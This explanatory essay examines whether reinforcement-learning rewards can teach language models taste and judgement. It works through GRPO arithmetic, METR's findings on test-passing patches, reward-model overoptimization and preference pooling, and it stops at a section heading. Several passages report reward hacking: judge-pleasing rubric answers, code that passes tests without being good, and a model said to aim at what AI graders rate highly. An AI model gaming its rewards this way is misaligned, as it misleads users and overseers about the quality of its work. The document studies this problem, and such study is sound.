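# Can reinforcement learning rewards teach AI models taste and judgement?

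## Taste, judgement, test-taking and how rewards train a model

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its outputs and adjusting the program so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a model has learned to predict text. It has made models much better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Much valuable work can't be checked this way. An essay, a research plan or a piece of software can meet every stated requirement and still be poor, and people who know the field can often tell.

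A small programming task shows the difference between test-taking and judgement. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 configurations of AI coding systems a C++ function called `add` and asked them to extend it to more kinds of number in three steps: first `int`, then `float` and `double`, then `long long`. Seventeen of the 23 wrote a separate copy of the function for each kind. The alternative is a template, a single definition that leaves the kind of number open. Both versions pass all the unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour), because the tests check only that the sums are right. An experienced engineer would choose the template because it needs no new code for the next kind of number, while the other version needs another copy each time.

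Zhu and colleagues built 21 such tasks, each with a tempting shortcut, and 64 of the 483 results (13.3%) passed every functional test but failed a hidden check on the code's structure. Tasks designed as traps cannot show how often this happens in ordinary work. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, comes closer to showing that. METR had four maintainers, who decide what goes into open-source projects, review 296 AI-written patches without knowing which came from a machine. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or did not fix the problem, so the rejections were not all about finer points of quality. The models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and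 had one attempt each, with no feedback, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what current models can do.

Taste is the ability to tell better from worse where no rule settles the matter, and to produce the better. In the `add` case, Zhu and colleagues use a rule that checks for the template automatically, but someone with taste had to write that rule, and it works for only one task.

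Judgement is the ability to choose well under uncertainty, when the result comes late, is noisy or is never known. The `add` task also calls for some judgement, because the first request mentions only `int`, and an engineer who writes a template then is betting on requests that may never come.

Test-taking skill is the ability to score well on one measure of a quality without a matching gain on other measures of it. If a coding system learned to pass more unit tests but maintainers accepted no more of its patches, it would have gained test-taking skill.

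The definition of taste combines recognising good work with producing it, and a system can have one ability without the other. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, measure the two separately for research ideas. They score judging by the share of paired papers in which a model picks the one with the greater expected citations, and proposing by the expected impact of the model's own ideas. Zhu and colleagues measured only production. A system that wrote four copies of `add` might still have picked the template had it seen the two side by side. The distinction is useful in training because a system that can recognise good work can score the attempts of another that cannot yet produce it.

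### Hume's standard of taste

All this assumes that taste is more than preference. Engineers' liking for templates and critics' liking for Milton may be only preferences, in which case training on them would teach a model one group's habits. *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, sets out this objection in full before answering it. On this argument, a belief can be wrong because it refers to a fact outside the mind, but a sentiment refers only to itself, so a thousand different feelings about the same poem are all equally right.

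Hume observes that in practice nobody treats all tastes as equal. People dismiss a critic who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton, and the equality of tastes seems plausible only when the works are nearly equal. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. A feeling can therefore respond to a real quality of an object that most people miss. Hume adds that the two men's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, though this would have been harder to prove.

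In software, later work sometimes shows whether a judgement about quality was right. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI agent builds a second change on both a human-written and an agent-written version of the same first change. In one example, both versions pass the first round of tests, but the second change works on the human version and fails on the agent's. Standard maintainability metrics, computed from the text of the code, generally did not explain such differences. Subtle differences in how the code validated inputs and handled errors predicted them better. An experienced reviewer might sense flaws like these without being able to prove them at the time.

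Physical evidence can rarely settle whether a judgement of taste is right, so Hume rests the standard on people. A true judge has good sense, delicacy (the power to notice small ingredients in a mixture), practice in the particular art, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The "joint verdict" of such judges is the standard of taste. Hume also holds that practice improves the judging of work in the same way as it improves the doing, which is relevant to training models.

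It is less clear how to find these judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* recounts that earlier commentators found the account circular, since good art is what true judges endorse and true judges are those who endorse good art. The five qualities break the circle, but someone must still decide whether a critic's responses are delicate enough and rest on the right comparisons, and that decision itself takes taste. Hume replies that this is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. That seems fair for practice, since one can count the patches a maintainer has reviewed, but it is harder to see how to establish delicacy as a fact.

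True judges may not agree either. Hume accepts that some differences in taste are blameless, as when a reader prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and says that no standard can settle them. It is hard to tell a blameless difference from a prejudice. METR's experiment gives some idea of how much qualified people disagree. METR resubmitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic tools, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to acceptance, so most of the disagreement was over patches that were close to acceptable and nearly equal in quality.

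Hume also seems to waver between the judges and the rules. Some readers take his standard to be the general rules of art, which he says are drawn from experience. Anyone designing a reward faces the same choice between collecting experts' verdicts and writing down their criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark that uses written criteria, with maintainers spending more than 40 hours on each task. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings. A programmer can print a long warning by sending every line through the function, or by sending the first line through it and the rest straight to the error stream. Both methods print exactly the same text, but the maintainer's criteria accept only the first. The second works until someone changes where the function writes.

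Hume did not ask whether everyone ought to want the true judge's taste. In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) quotes the philosopher Alexander Nehamas, who thinks a world where everyone found beauty in the same places would be a nightmare. Riggle doubts that uniformity itself is the problem and worries more about the loss of personal attachments to particular works. But uniformity is a practical concern for a model that helps many people with their writing, because a reward built on a single verdict could push all of them towards the same prose.

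### How a reward changes a model

Training runs in a loop. It starts with a prompt, such as the request to extend `add`. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several outputs, and they differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly by chance. Some procedure gives each output a reward, the number that training tries to raise. An update then changes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the loop moves on to new prompts. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the core of the update as

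$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy gives to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The gradient term is the direction of change that makes the token more likely. $\Psi_t$ is a single number for how good the outcome was. If it is positive the token becomes more likely next time, and if it is negative, less likely.

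Methods differ mainly in how they get from the reward to $\Psi_t$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used one, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which compares each output with the others written for the same prompt. This spares it a value function, a learned estimate of how well an unfinished output will turn out. For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

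$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token in the output gets that same advantage as its $\Psi_t$. Two brakes limit the change: a cap beyond which a further shift in a token's probability earns no more credit, and a penalty for drifting away from a frozen earlier copy of the model.

Suppose the policy writes four versions of `add`, and the first and fourth pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, each reward lies 0.5 away from it, and so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. The advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, but the arithmetic is the same.)

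If the first output is the template and the fourth is the version with four copies, both have an advantage of +1 and training reinforces them equally. The update uses only that number, not the reason the output earned it. The fourth output would also have earned +1 if it had passed by luck or through a gap in the tests. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described this kind of learning as "sucking supervision through a straw" in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

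Once all four programs pass the test, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1. Every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing more from that prompt, however much better one of the programs may be. Learning from the test therefore stops at about the point where an engineer would start to discuss quality. A pass-or-fail reward carries the most information when about half the attempts succeed, according to an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site.

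GRPO doesn't require rewards to be 0 or 1. If a grader gave the template 1, the four copies 0.6 and the two failures 0, the advantages would be about +1.4, +0.5, −0.9 and −0.9, and the policy would learn to favour the template. GRPO can therefore teach taste if the rewards reflect it, but it can just as easily train the model on noise. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. Lambert describes a variant that omits this division, but it learns less from hard problems that only one attempt in many solves.

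Training therefore depends on a trustworthy source for a score such as 0.6. In an April 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy attributes the rapid progress of coding models partly to unit tests, which a program either passes or fails. He contrasts this with writing, which is much harder to judge explicitly.

A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as a match with a known answer or a passed unit test. It is easy to compute and consistent, but it doesn't measure anything the check leaves out. A reward model learns from people's choices to predict which of two outputs they would prefer. Its score then serves as the reward, so training can extend to essays or advice, where no mechanical check exists.

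A judge model is a language model that grades or compares outputs. Tong and colleagues trained one to pick the more-cited of two papers, then used its choices as the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria, each marked met or not met, and the weighted total is the reward. A judge model normally does the marking, so a rubric can fail because the criteria are poor or because the judge marks them incorrectly.

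### Proxy, target and reward hacking

In each case, training rewards a quantity, the proxy, in the hope of improving the quality it stands for, the target. For the `add` task, the proxy is the number of tests passed and the target is good code. The two usually rise together at first, because a program that fails its tests is seldom good. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while the target stays flat or falls. It can be crude, as when a program recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or look innocent, as when answers grow longer because graders tend to credit length. It can happen without any intent on the policy's part, because if an output happens to score above its group, the update makes similar outputs more common.

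Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models on medical and science questions, using one judge model to mark the answers against a rubric. A panel of three stronger models from different developers also scored the answers but was kept out of the training. When the training judge was weak, its scores kept rising while the panel's scores for the same answers levelled off, because the judge gave credit for criteria the answers had not met. A stronger training judge closed most of that gap but left a different problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges assessing the answers without it preferred the model as it was before training. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubric had not adequately guarded against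 this.

The natural way to test any reward signal is therefore to check whether held-out judges, people or models that had no part in the reward, also rate the policy's outputs higher as the reward rises. If they do, the policy has learned something broader than what the reward measures; if they don't, it has only become better at test-taking.

The test is only as good as its judges, which was also Hume's difficulty. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth, since its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Their experiment also shows that both the judges and the standard they apply have to be kept out of training. The panel had no part in the reward, yet its members approved of the trained model when they used the training rubric. They detected the decline only when they judged without it.

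## Rewards for checkable answers

A verifiable reward depends only on the end result, not on how readable the work is, whether the problem was worth solving, or whether the model should have stopped earlier.

Suppose a school's software crashes when it prints the report for a class with no marks, because its `average` function divides by the number of marks. The tests check that the function returns 0 for an empty list and still works for ordinary ones. The policy makes four attempts. The first adds two lines to handle the empty list. The second wraps the whole function in a handler that returns 0 after any error, so one mark typed as a word will now turn a class's average into 0 without warning. The third makes the two-line fix and then rewrites 400 lines elsewhere in the file. The fourth contains no code, only the question of whether a class with no marks should show 0, since parents might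 think every pupil had failed.

The first three attempts pass and the fourth fails, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth about −1.73. The careless handler gets the same advantage as the careful fix. Every token in the third attempt gets that advantage too, so training encourages the 400 unnecessary lines along with the two useful ones. The fourth attempt, the question, was arguably the best response, but training discourages it three times as strongly as it encourages any of the others.

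A developer could close these gaps with a test for misspelt marks, a limit on the number of changed lines and a simulated user who answers questions. But each fix covers only a fault that someone has already thought of.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* the puzzle of why models did very well on hard evaluations but still stumbled in ordinary use. He gave the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

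One of Sutskever's explanations concerns the choice of training environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring them. Earlier in training, when a model learns to predict text, developers hardly had to choose the data because they used all the text they could get. In reinforcement learning, they have to choose the environments. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams building new ones, and he thinks these teams take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps without meaning to, because they want good scores on release day. Patel remarked that on this account the researchers are the ones doing the reward hacking.

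The other explanation is that models are much worse than people at applying what they learn on one kind of task to others. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every existing competition problem and then generate variations.

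The extra practice makes the first student's high score weaker evidence of general ability, because 10,000 hours of preparation could produce that score without much general ability. It needn't have made the student a worse engineer. The second student must have had something else to score well so quickly, which Sutskever calls the "it" factor without explaining where it comes from. By the same reasoning, a model's competition results are weak evidence of whether its taste in code is good or bad.

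The two explanations depend on each other. Developers' copying of the evaluations would matter little if models generalised as well as people do, and models would need to generalise less if the environments covered everything users want. But the remedies differ, as Patel pointed out. Developers could add more varied environments, such as one that trains a model to make the best application for some purpose, or they could look for a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else.

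Developers can start on the first remedy at once, but every new environment needs a score, and "the best application" has no answer key. Written criteria like those in Lu and colleagues' benchmark take experts a long time to produce. Sutskever considers poor generalisation the more fundamental problem. Evolution may explain why people learn to see and walk so easily, he argued, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so people probably have a better way of learning in general. He said he had ideas about what it was but couldn't discuss them. (Value functions are a separate matter for him, since he expects them mainly to make training faster.)

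Developers could help distinguish the two explanations by adding environments that reward maintainable code but not readability, and checking whether readability improves too. If it doesn't, they would have to reward each quality separately.

### Passing tests and merging code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured how far test results differ from the quality of software work by scoring the same work in two ways. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Algorithmic scoring used the projects' own tests. In holistic scoring, a person judged whether the project could merge (adopt) the code without substantial further work. METR spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, then examined one attempt per task for five kinds of fault: wrong or missing core functions, inadequate tests, poor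 documentation, formatting problems and other weaknesses in the code.

The agent passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of its submissions ready to merge. The estimate is rough because it comes from 18 tasks and one model. METR's own staff also did the judging. Still, a test of the program's behaviour would miss most of the five faults.

In a later study, METR had outside judges, who maintain the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects, review 296 patches. The share of patches they would have merged was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the automatic tests. According to LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, they would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the patches that passed, depending on the model. METR also found signs that the maintainers' assessments were improving more slowly from model to model than the test scores were,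 though it considers this finding weaker. If it holds up, this finding would matter more than the gap itself, because models can improve on both measures while the gap stays constant, whereas a widening gap would suggest that they are getting better at taking tests.

Neither study shows that reinforcement learning caused the gap. METR would have had to compare the same model before and after training to show that.

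Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes in a review of coding benchmarks that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to validate that particular change. Such tests can fail a different solution that is just as good. Training on them can therefore reward a policy for guessing what the original author did, a skill with little other use.

### New ability or better aim

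Researchers also disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards adds to a model's abilities or only makes it more reliable at giving answers it could already give occasionally.

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts before training. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is then 99.4%. If training raises the success rate to 80%, the model becomes forty times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but pass@256 barely rises. Now suppose the model solved another problem on 1% of attempts, and training cut this to zero by favouring one approach. Pass@256 for that problem falls from 92% to 0.

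*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model in training tends to learn only from outputs it has sampled, so it learns nothing from a group in which every output is wrong. The paper proves that such training cannot reach a solution to which the original model gives zero probability. Language models give almost nothing a probability of exactly zero, so the paper's experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. In the experiments, the correct answers that models could no longer reach after training outnumbered the new ones they could.

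In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by about 29 percentage points, rewarding incorrect answers by about 24, and rewarding answers at random by about 21. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had. One candidate is its habit of reasoning by writing computer code, which became more frequent. The same spurious rewards often failed to improve models from other families.

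Later work makes it harder to generalise from either paper. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 could often complete the text of MATH-500 problems when given only the first part, which suggests it had seen them before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady gains. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

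Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model some operations on text, then rewarded it for working out the result of applying two in a row. The model could then handle longer chains. Its skill at combining operations also carried over to a different task whose basic steps it already knew. This is the kind of transfer that Sutskever finds lacking, although the operations were simple and had exact answers.

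### The proofs of 2026

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. By late 2026, the leading models were solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model produced them after trying about 4,000 problems, mostly with one standard prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution.

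One of the manuscripts proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large systems of equations that each fix the difference between two variables. The conjecture states that finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), reports in *The Mathocalypse* that she thinks the proof introduces a completely new code. A code here is a redundant way of writing information so that a few spot checks can expose errors. Earlier attempts had got stuck on the limitations of two standard codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code. In the abstract of a later talk, which Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *More podcasts,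 conversations, talks*, Moshkovitz calls the new code "Hadamard with a noise test", so it is recognisably derived from the Hadamard Code.

An earlier result fits the sharpening view better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains that the model used established tools from algebraic number theory, an approach the mathematicians involved had thought far-fetched. The mathematician Thomas Bloom attributed its success to extraordinary patience and wide technical knowledge. The Unique Games proof also needed a new construction.

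We can't tell from the proofs how much verifiable rewards contributed, since the model's size, its earlier training and its long search for each solution may all have helped. But the proofs make it hard to believe that this kind of training sets a low limit on what models can do. The chance that a model without this training would write such a proof in one attempt must be tiny, so saying that it already had the ability means little in practice.

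Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check establishes only that a proof is correct. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the Unique Games manuscript felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She spent weeks working through it with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and her three-hour public lecture still did not reach the last main part of the argument.

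A pass-or-fail reward would also give a correct proof the same score whatever its length. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that it soon shrank to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 with extreme compression.

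Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had already made a broader objection in September. In their declaration, published by Terence Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argue that when people solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new insight, and years of talks and simplification then turned it into something a student could learn. AI can now produce the solution without the insight or the years of explanation. Their point resembles Sutskever's about the two students, because in both cases a result that used to be good evidence of something deeper is now weaker evidence of it.

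People also chose the 4,000 problems. Defector notes that mathematicians use "taste" to mean their sense of which techniques will work and which new questions are worth asking, and that they develop it while struggling with old questions. A reward for settling a given statement gives no credit for choosing a good one.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disputes the medallists' objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages that no individual could fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in much the same way.

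The Unique Games case partly supports him, because Moshkovitz and her colleagues found an idea in the proof that they could explain to others. But this took several of the field's leading experts weeks, and OpenAI released hundreds of results on the same day. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post carried by Planet Musings (2026), doubts that there are enough experts for this work. He thinks models need to become much better at simplifying their own arguments.

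### User reports on GPT-6.2 Astra

Complaints about one of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, concern its judgement more than its ability. These are opinions from people who chose to comment, not measurements. Mowshowitz, who collected them in his newsletter, thinks the model is highly intelligent but unwise. He says it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also warns users to watch for reward hacking, because the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. The company Every, whose team of 30 tried Astra on their own work, found that it stopped too soon when building complete programs and wrote worse than its predecessor.

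Other users praised Astra, especially for mathematics and other hard, well-defined problems. One said it had finished a project he had spent two months on with another model. Another said that when coding it was as intelligent as the leading Claude models, with worse judgement but much clearer writing. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributed part of Astra's lead on a test of professional tasks to its asking permission before acting in healthcare and insurance work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the release that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

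## Rewards learned from people's choices

Unit tests can't establish that a story is good or that an assistant is pleasant to work with, so developers ask raters to choose between two answers to the same prompt. Training needs far more scores than people could supply, so a reward model learns from the raters' choices and scores new answers in their place.

A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number instead of text. The standard way to fit that number to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) set out in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

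$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. For each recorded pair, training shifts the scores in favour of the answer the rater chose, and the shift is larger when the reward model had given that answer a lower chance. The shift for a chosen answer given a 12% chance is about seven times as large as for one given 88%.

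The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score can't show whether an answer is good or merely better than the alternative. The gap also measures how often people choose an answer, not how much better they think it is. A gap of 1 could mean that 73% of raters chose one story because they slightly preferred its rhythm, or because they couldn't bear the other one.

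### Averaging different tastes

Suppose half the raters like spare prose and half like ornate prose, and they compare three stories: a spare one, an ornate one and a blend of the two. For the first group, the spare story is 1 point better than the blend, and the blend is 2 points better than the ornate story. For the second group, the ornate story is 1 point better than the blend, and the blend is 2 points better than the spare story. When the raters choose between the blend and the spare story, the first group picks the blend 27% of the time and the second group picks it 88% of the time, so together they pick it 57.5% of the time. They pick the blend over the ornate story equally often, and they split evenly between the spare and ornate stories.

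A reward model trained on the pooled choices will score the blend about 0.3 above the other two, even though neither group likes the blend best. The reward model predicts the pooled choices exactly, so it has made no mistake. If the policy then writes one story of each kind, GRPO gives the blend an advantage of +1.4 and the other two −0.7 each. Training therefore discourages both of the stories that some readers would have liked most. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, it discourages them just as strongly as if nearly everyone had preferred the blend.

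Adding more raters would not help, because pooling their choices discards the information about who liked what. A developer would have to keep the groups apart, for example by training a reward model for each or by specifying whose taste a single model should predict. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from spring 2025, acknowledges that no single default personality could suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. The company said it was working on letting users choose among several.

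### The rise and fall of the true score

A reward model of one consistent taste can still fail if the policy is trained on it for too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

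The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. (More exactly, $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) The constant $\alpha$ sets the early rate of gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gain wears off. A little calculus puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. By the time the policy has moved $e$ times as far, about 2.7 times, the whole gain has gone and the gold model rates the policy no higher than before training.

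They also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. For this method, the formula was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose it using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fit the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Penalising the policy during reinforcement learning for drifting from its starting point only had the same effect as stopping earlier on the same curve.

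The fall in the gold score is more surprising than a levelling-off would be. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's score were the gold score plus simple random noise, the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy's. The fall suggests something worse than noise, such as the proxy overrating a feature that the policy can easily supply. Length is a likely example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

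Collecting more choices helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. On this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the predicted dependence on $M$ closely. But they too used a large reward model in place of people. Both studies show how a policy drifts away from the judge it learned from, and neither can show whether that judge had any taste.

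### Comparing stories that are equally correct

People's choices often reflect both taste and easier matters, such as factual errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to separate the two. Twenty language models wrote answers to creative prompts in English and Chinese, and an automatic screen removed answers with serious errors. Trained annotators graded the rest from 0 to 3. A pair of answers went into the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the grades were at least a point apart, and the lengths did not differ greatly. This left 1,800 pairs.

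Reward models that output only a score picked the better answer 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Fourteen judge models, used without special training, averaged 53.9%. According to the paper, reward models reach around 95% accuracy on RewardBench, a test built largely on safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions.

The paper's more encouraging headline figure, 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, comes from only one such model and covers only English.

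| Reward model | Type | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8 | 73.3 |

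The two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters are 25 points apart in English, so reasoning alone can't explain the high score. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model does no better in English than RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't reason. Judge models built for reasoning also had no consistent advantage over the other judges. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle differing preferences, found that a leading score-only model outscored a reasoning one on writing, 67.7% to 62.4%.

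The benchmark's English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of eight genres and one point apart in the eighth, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out both models raises the average for score-only models to 54.7%, so the main finding still holds. The paper also emphasizes how widely each model's accuracy varies by genre, citing AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. That score matches two right answers out of eleven, and most of the other Chinese poetry scores are also multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests they are based on only a handful of poems, too few to support much of a conclusion.

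Some score-only models do better than guessing. RM-Mistral's 62.6% accuracy over 1,200 English pairs is far too high to be luck. The benchmark shows that reward models of 2025 and earlier had generally learned little about good writing beyond the absence of faults, though a few had learned something more. A separate problem is that agreement between raters limits how high any model can score. A reward model that is right 53% of the time is nearly useless for training, because the policy will mostly learn from the reward model's noise and biases.

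### The eyeball kick

One such habit may be visible in the fiction of R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in early 2025. The blogger Nostalgebraist analysed its stories in a post called *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*. He calls the problem the "eyeball kick", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for a flashy stylistic move that catches the reader's attention at once. Scott Alexander discusses the post in a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. In one example he quotes, from either R1 or an experimental OpenAI model, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet and turns up coiled beneath the kitchen table.

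A single line like that can be effective, but the style becomes a problem when it is repeated. Another writer, Coagulopath, complained that the models drew on 20 or 30 stock images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and kept joining abstract things to concrete ones. A reader's comment on the newsletter justismills picks out R1's phrase about trying to "carve God from the wood of your own hunger", which sounds profound but is hard to make sense of.

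Alexander suggests that raters with little training, reading quickly, rewarded these tricks. A rater who spends a minute on two stories will notice a striking image but may not notice that it's empty, and won't see the same image return in the next hundred stories. A small model trained to impress such raters would then learn the easiest tricks that they reward. Alexander compares this with a Kenyan writer's essay about the national primary school exam, where pupils learned to open with a proverb and to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked" because markers rewarded it. The pupils' skill was partly test-taking, and the style persisted after the exam.

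This explanation is conjecture. Alexander says only that R1 was "likely" trained on human ratings. Testing the idea would require checking whether raters chose the stories with more eyeball kicks, and whether the kicks became more common during that stage of training. Models may also pick up such habits by copying their training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced another stock pattern, stories about someone called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used to refine one open model.

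### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

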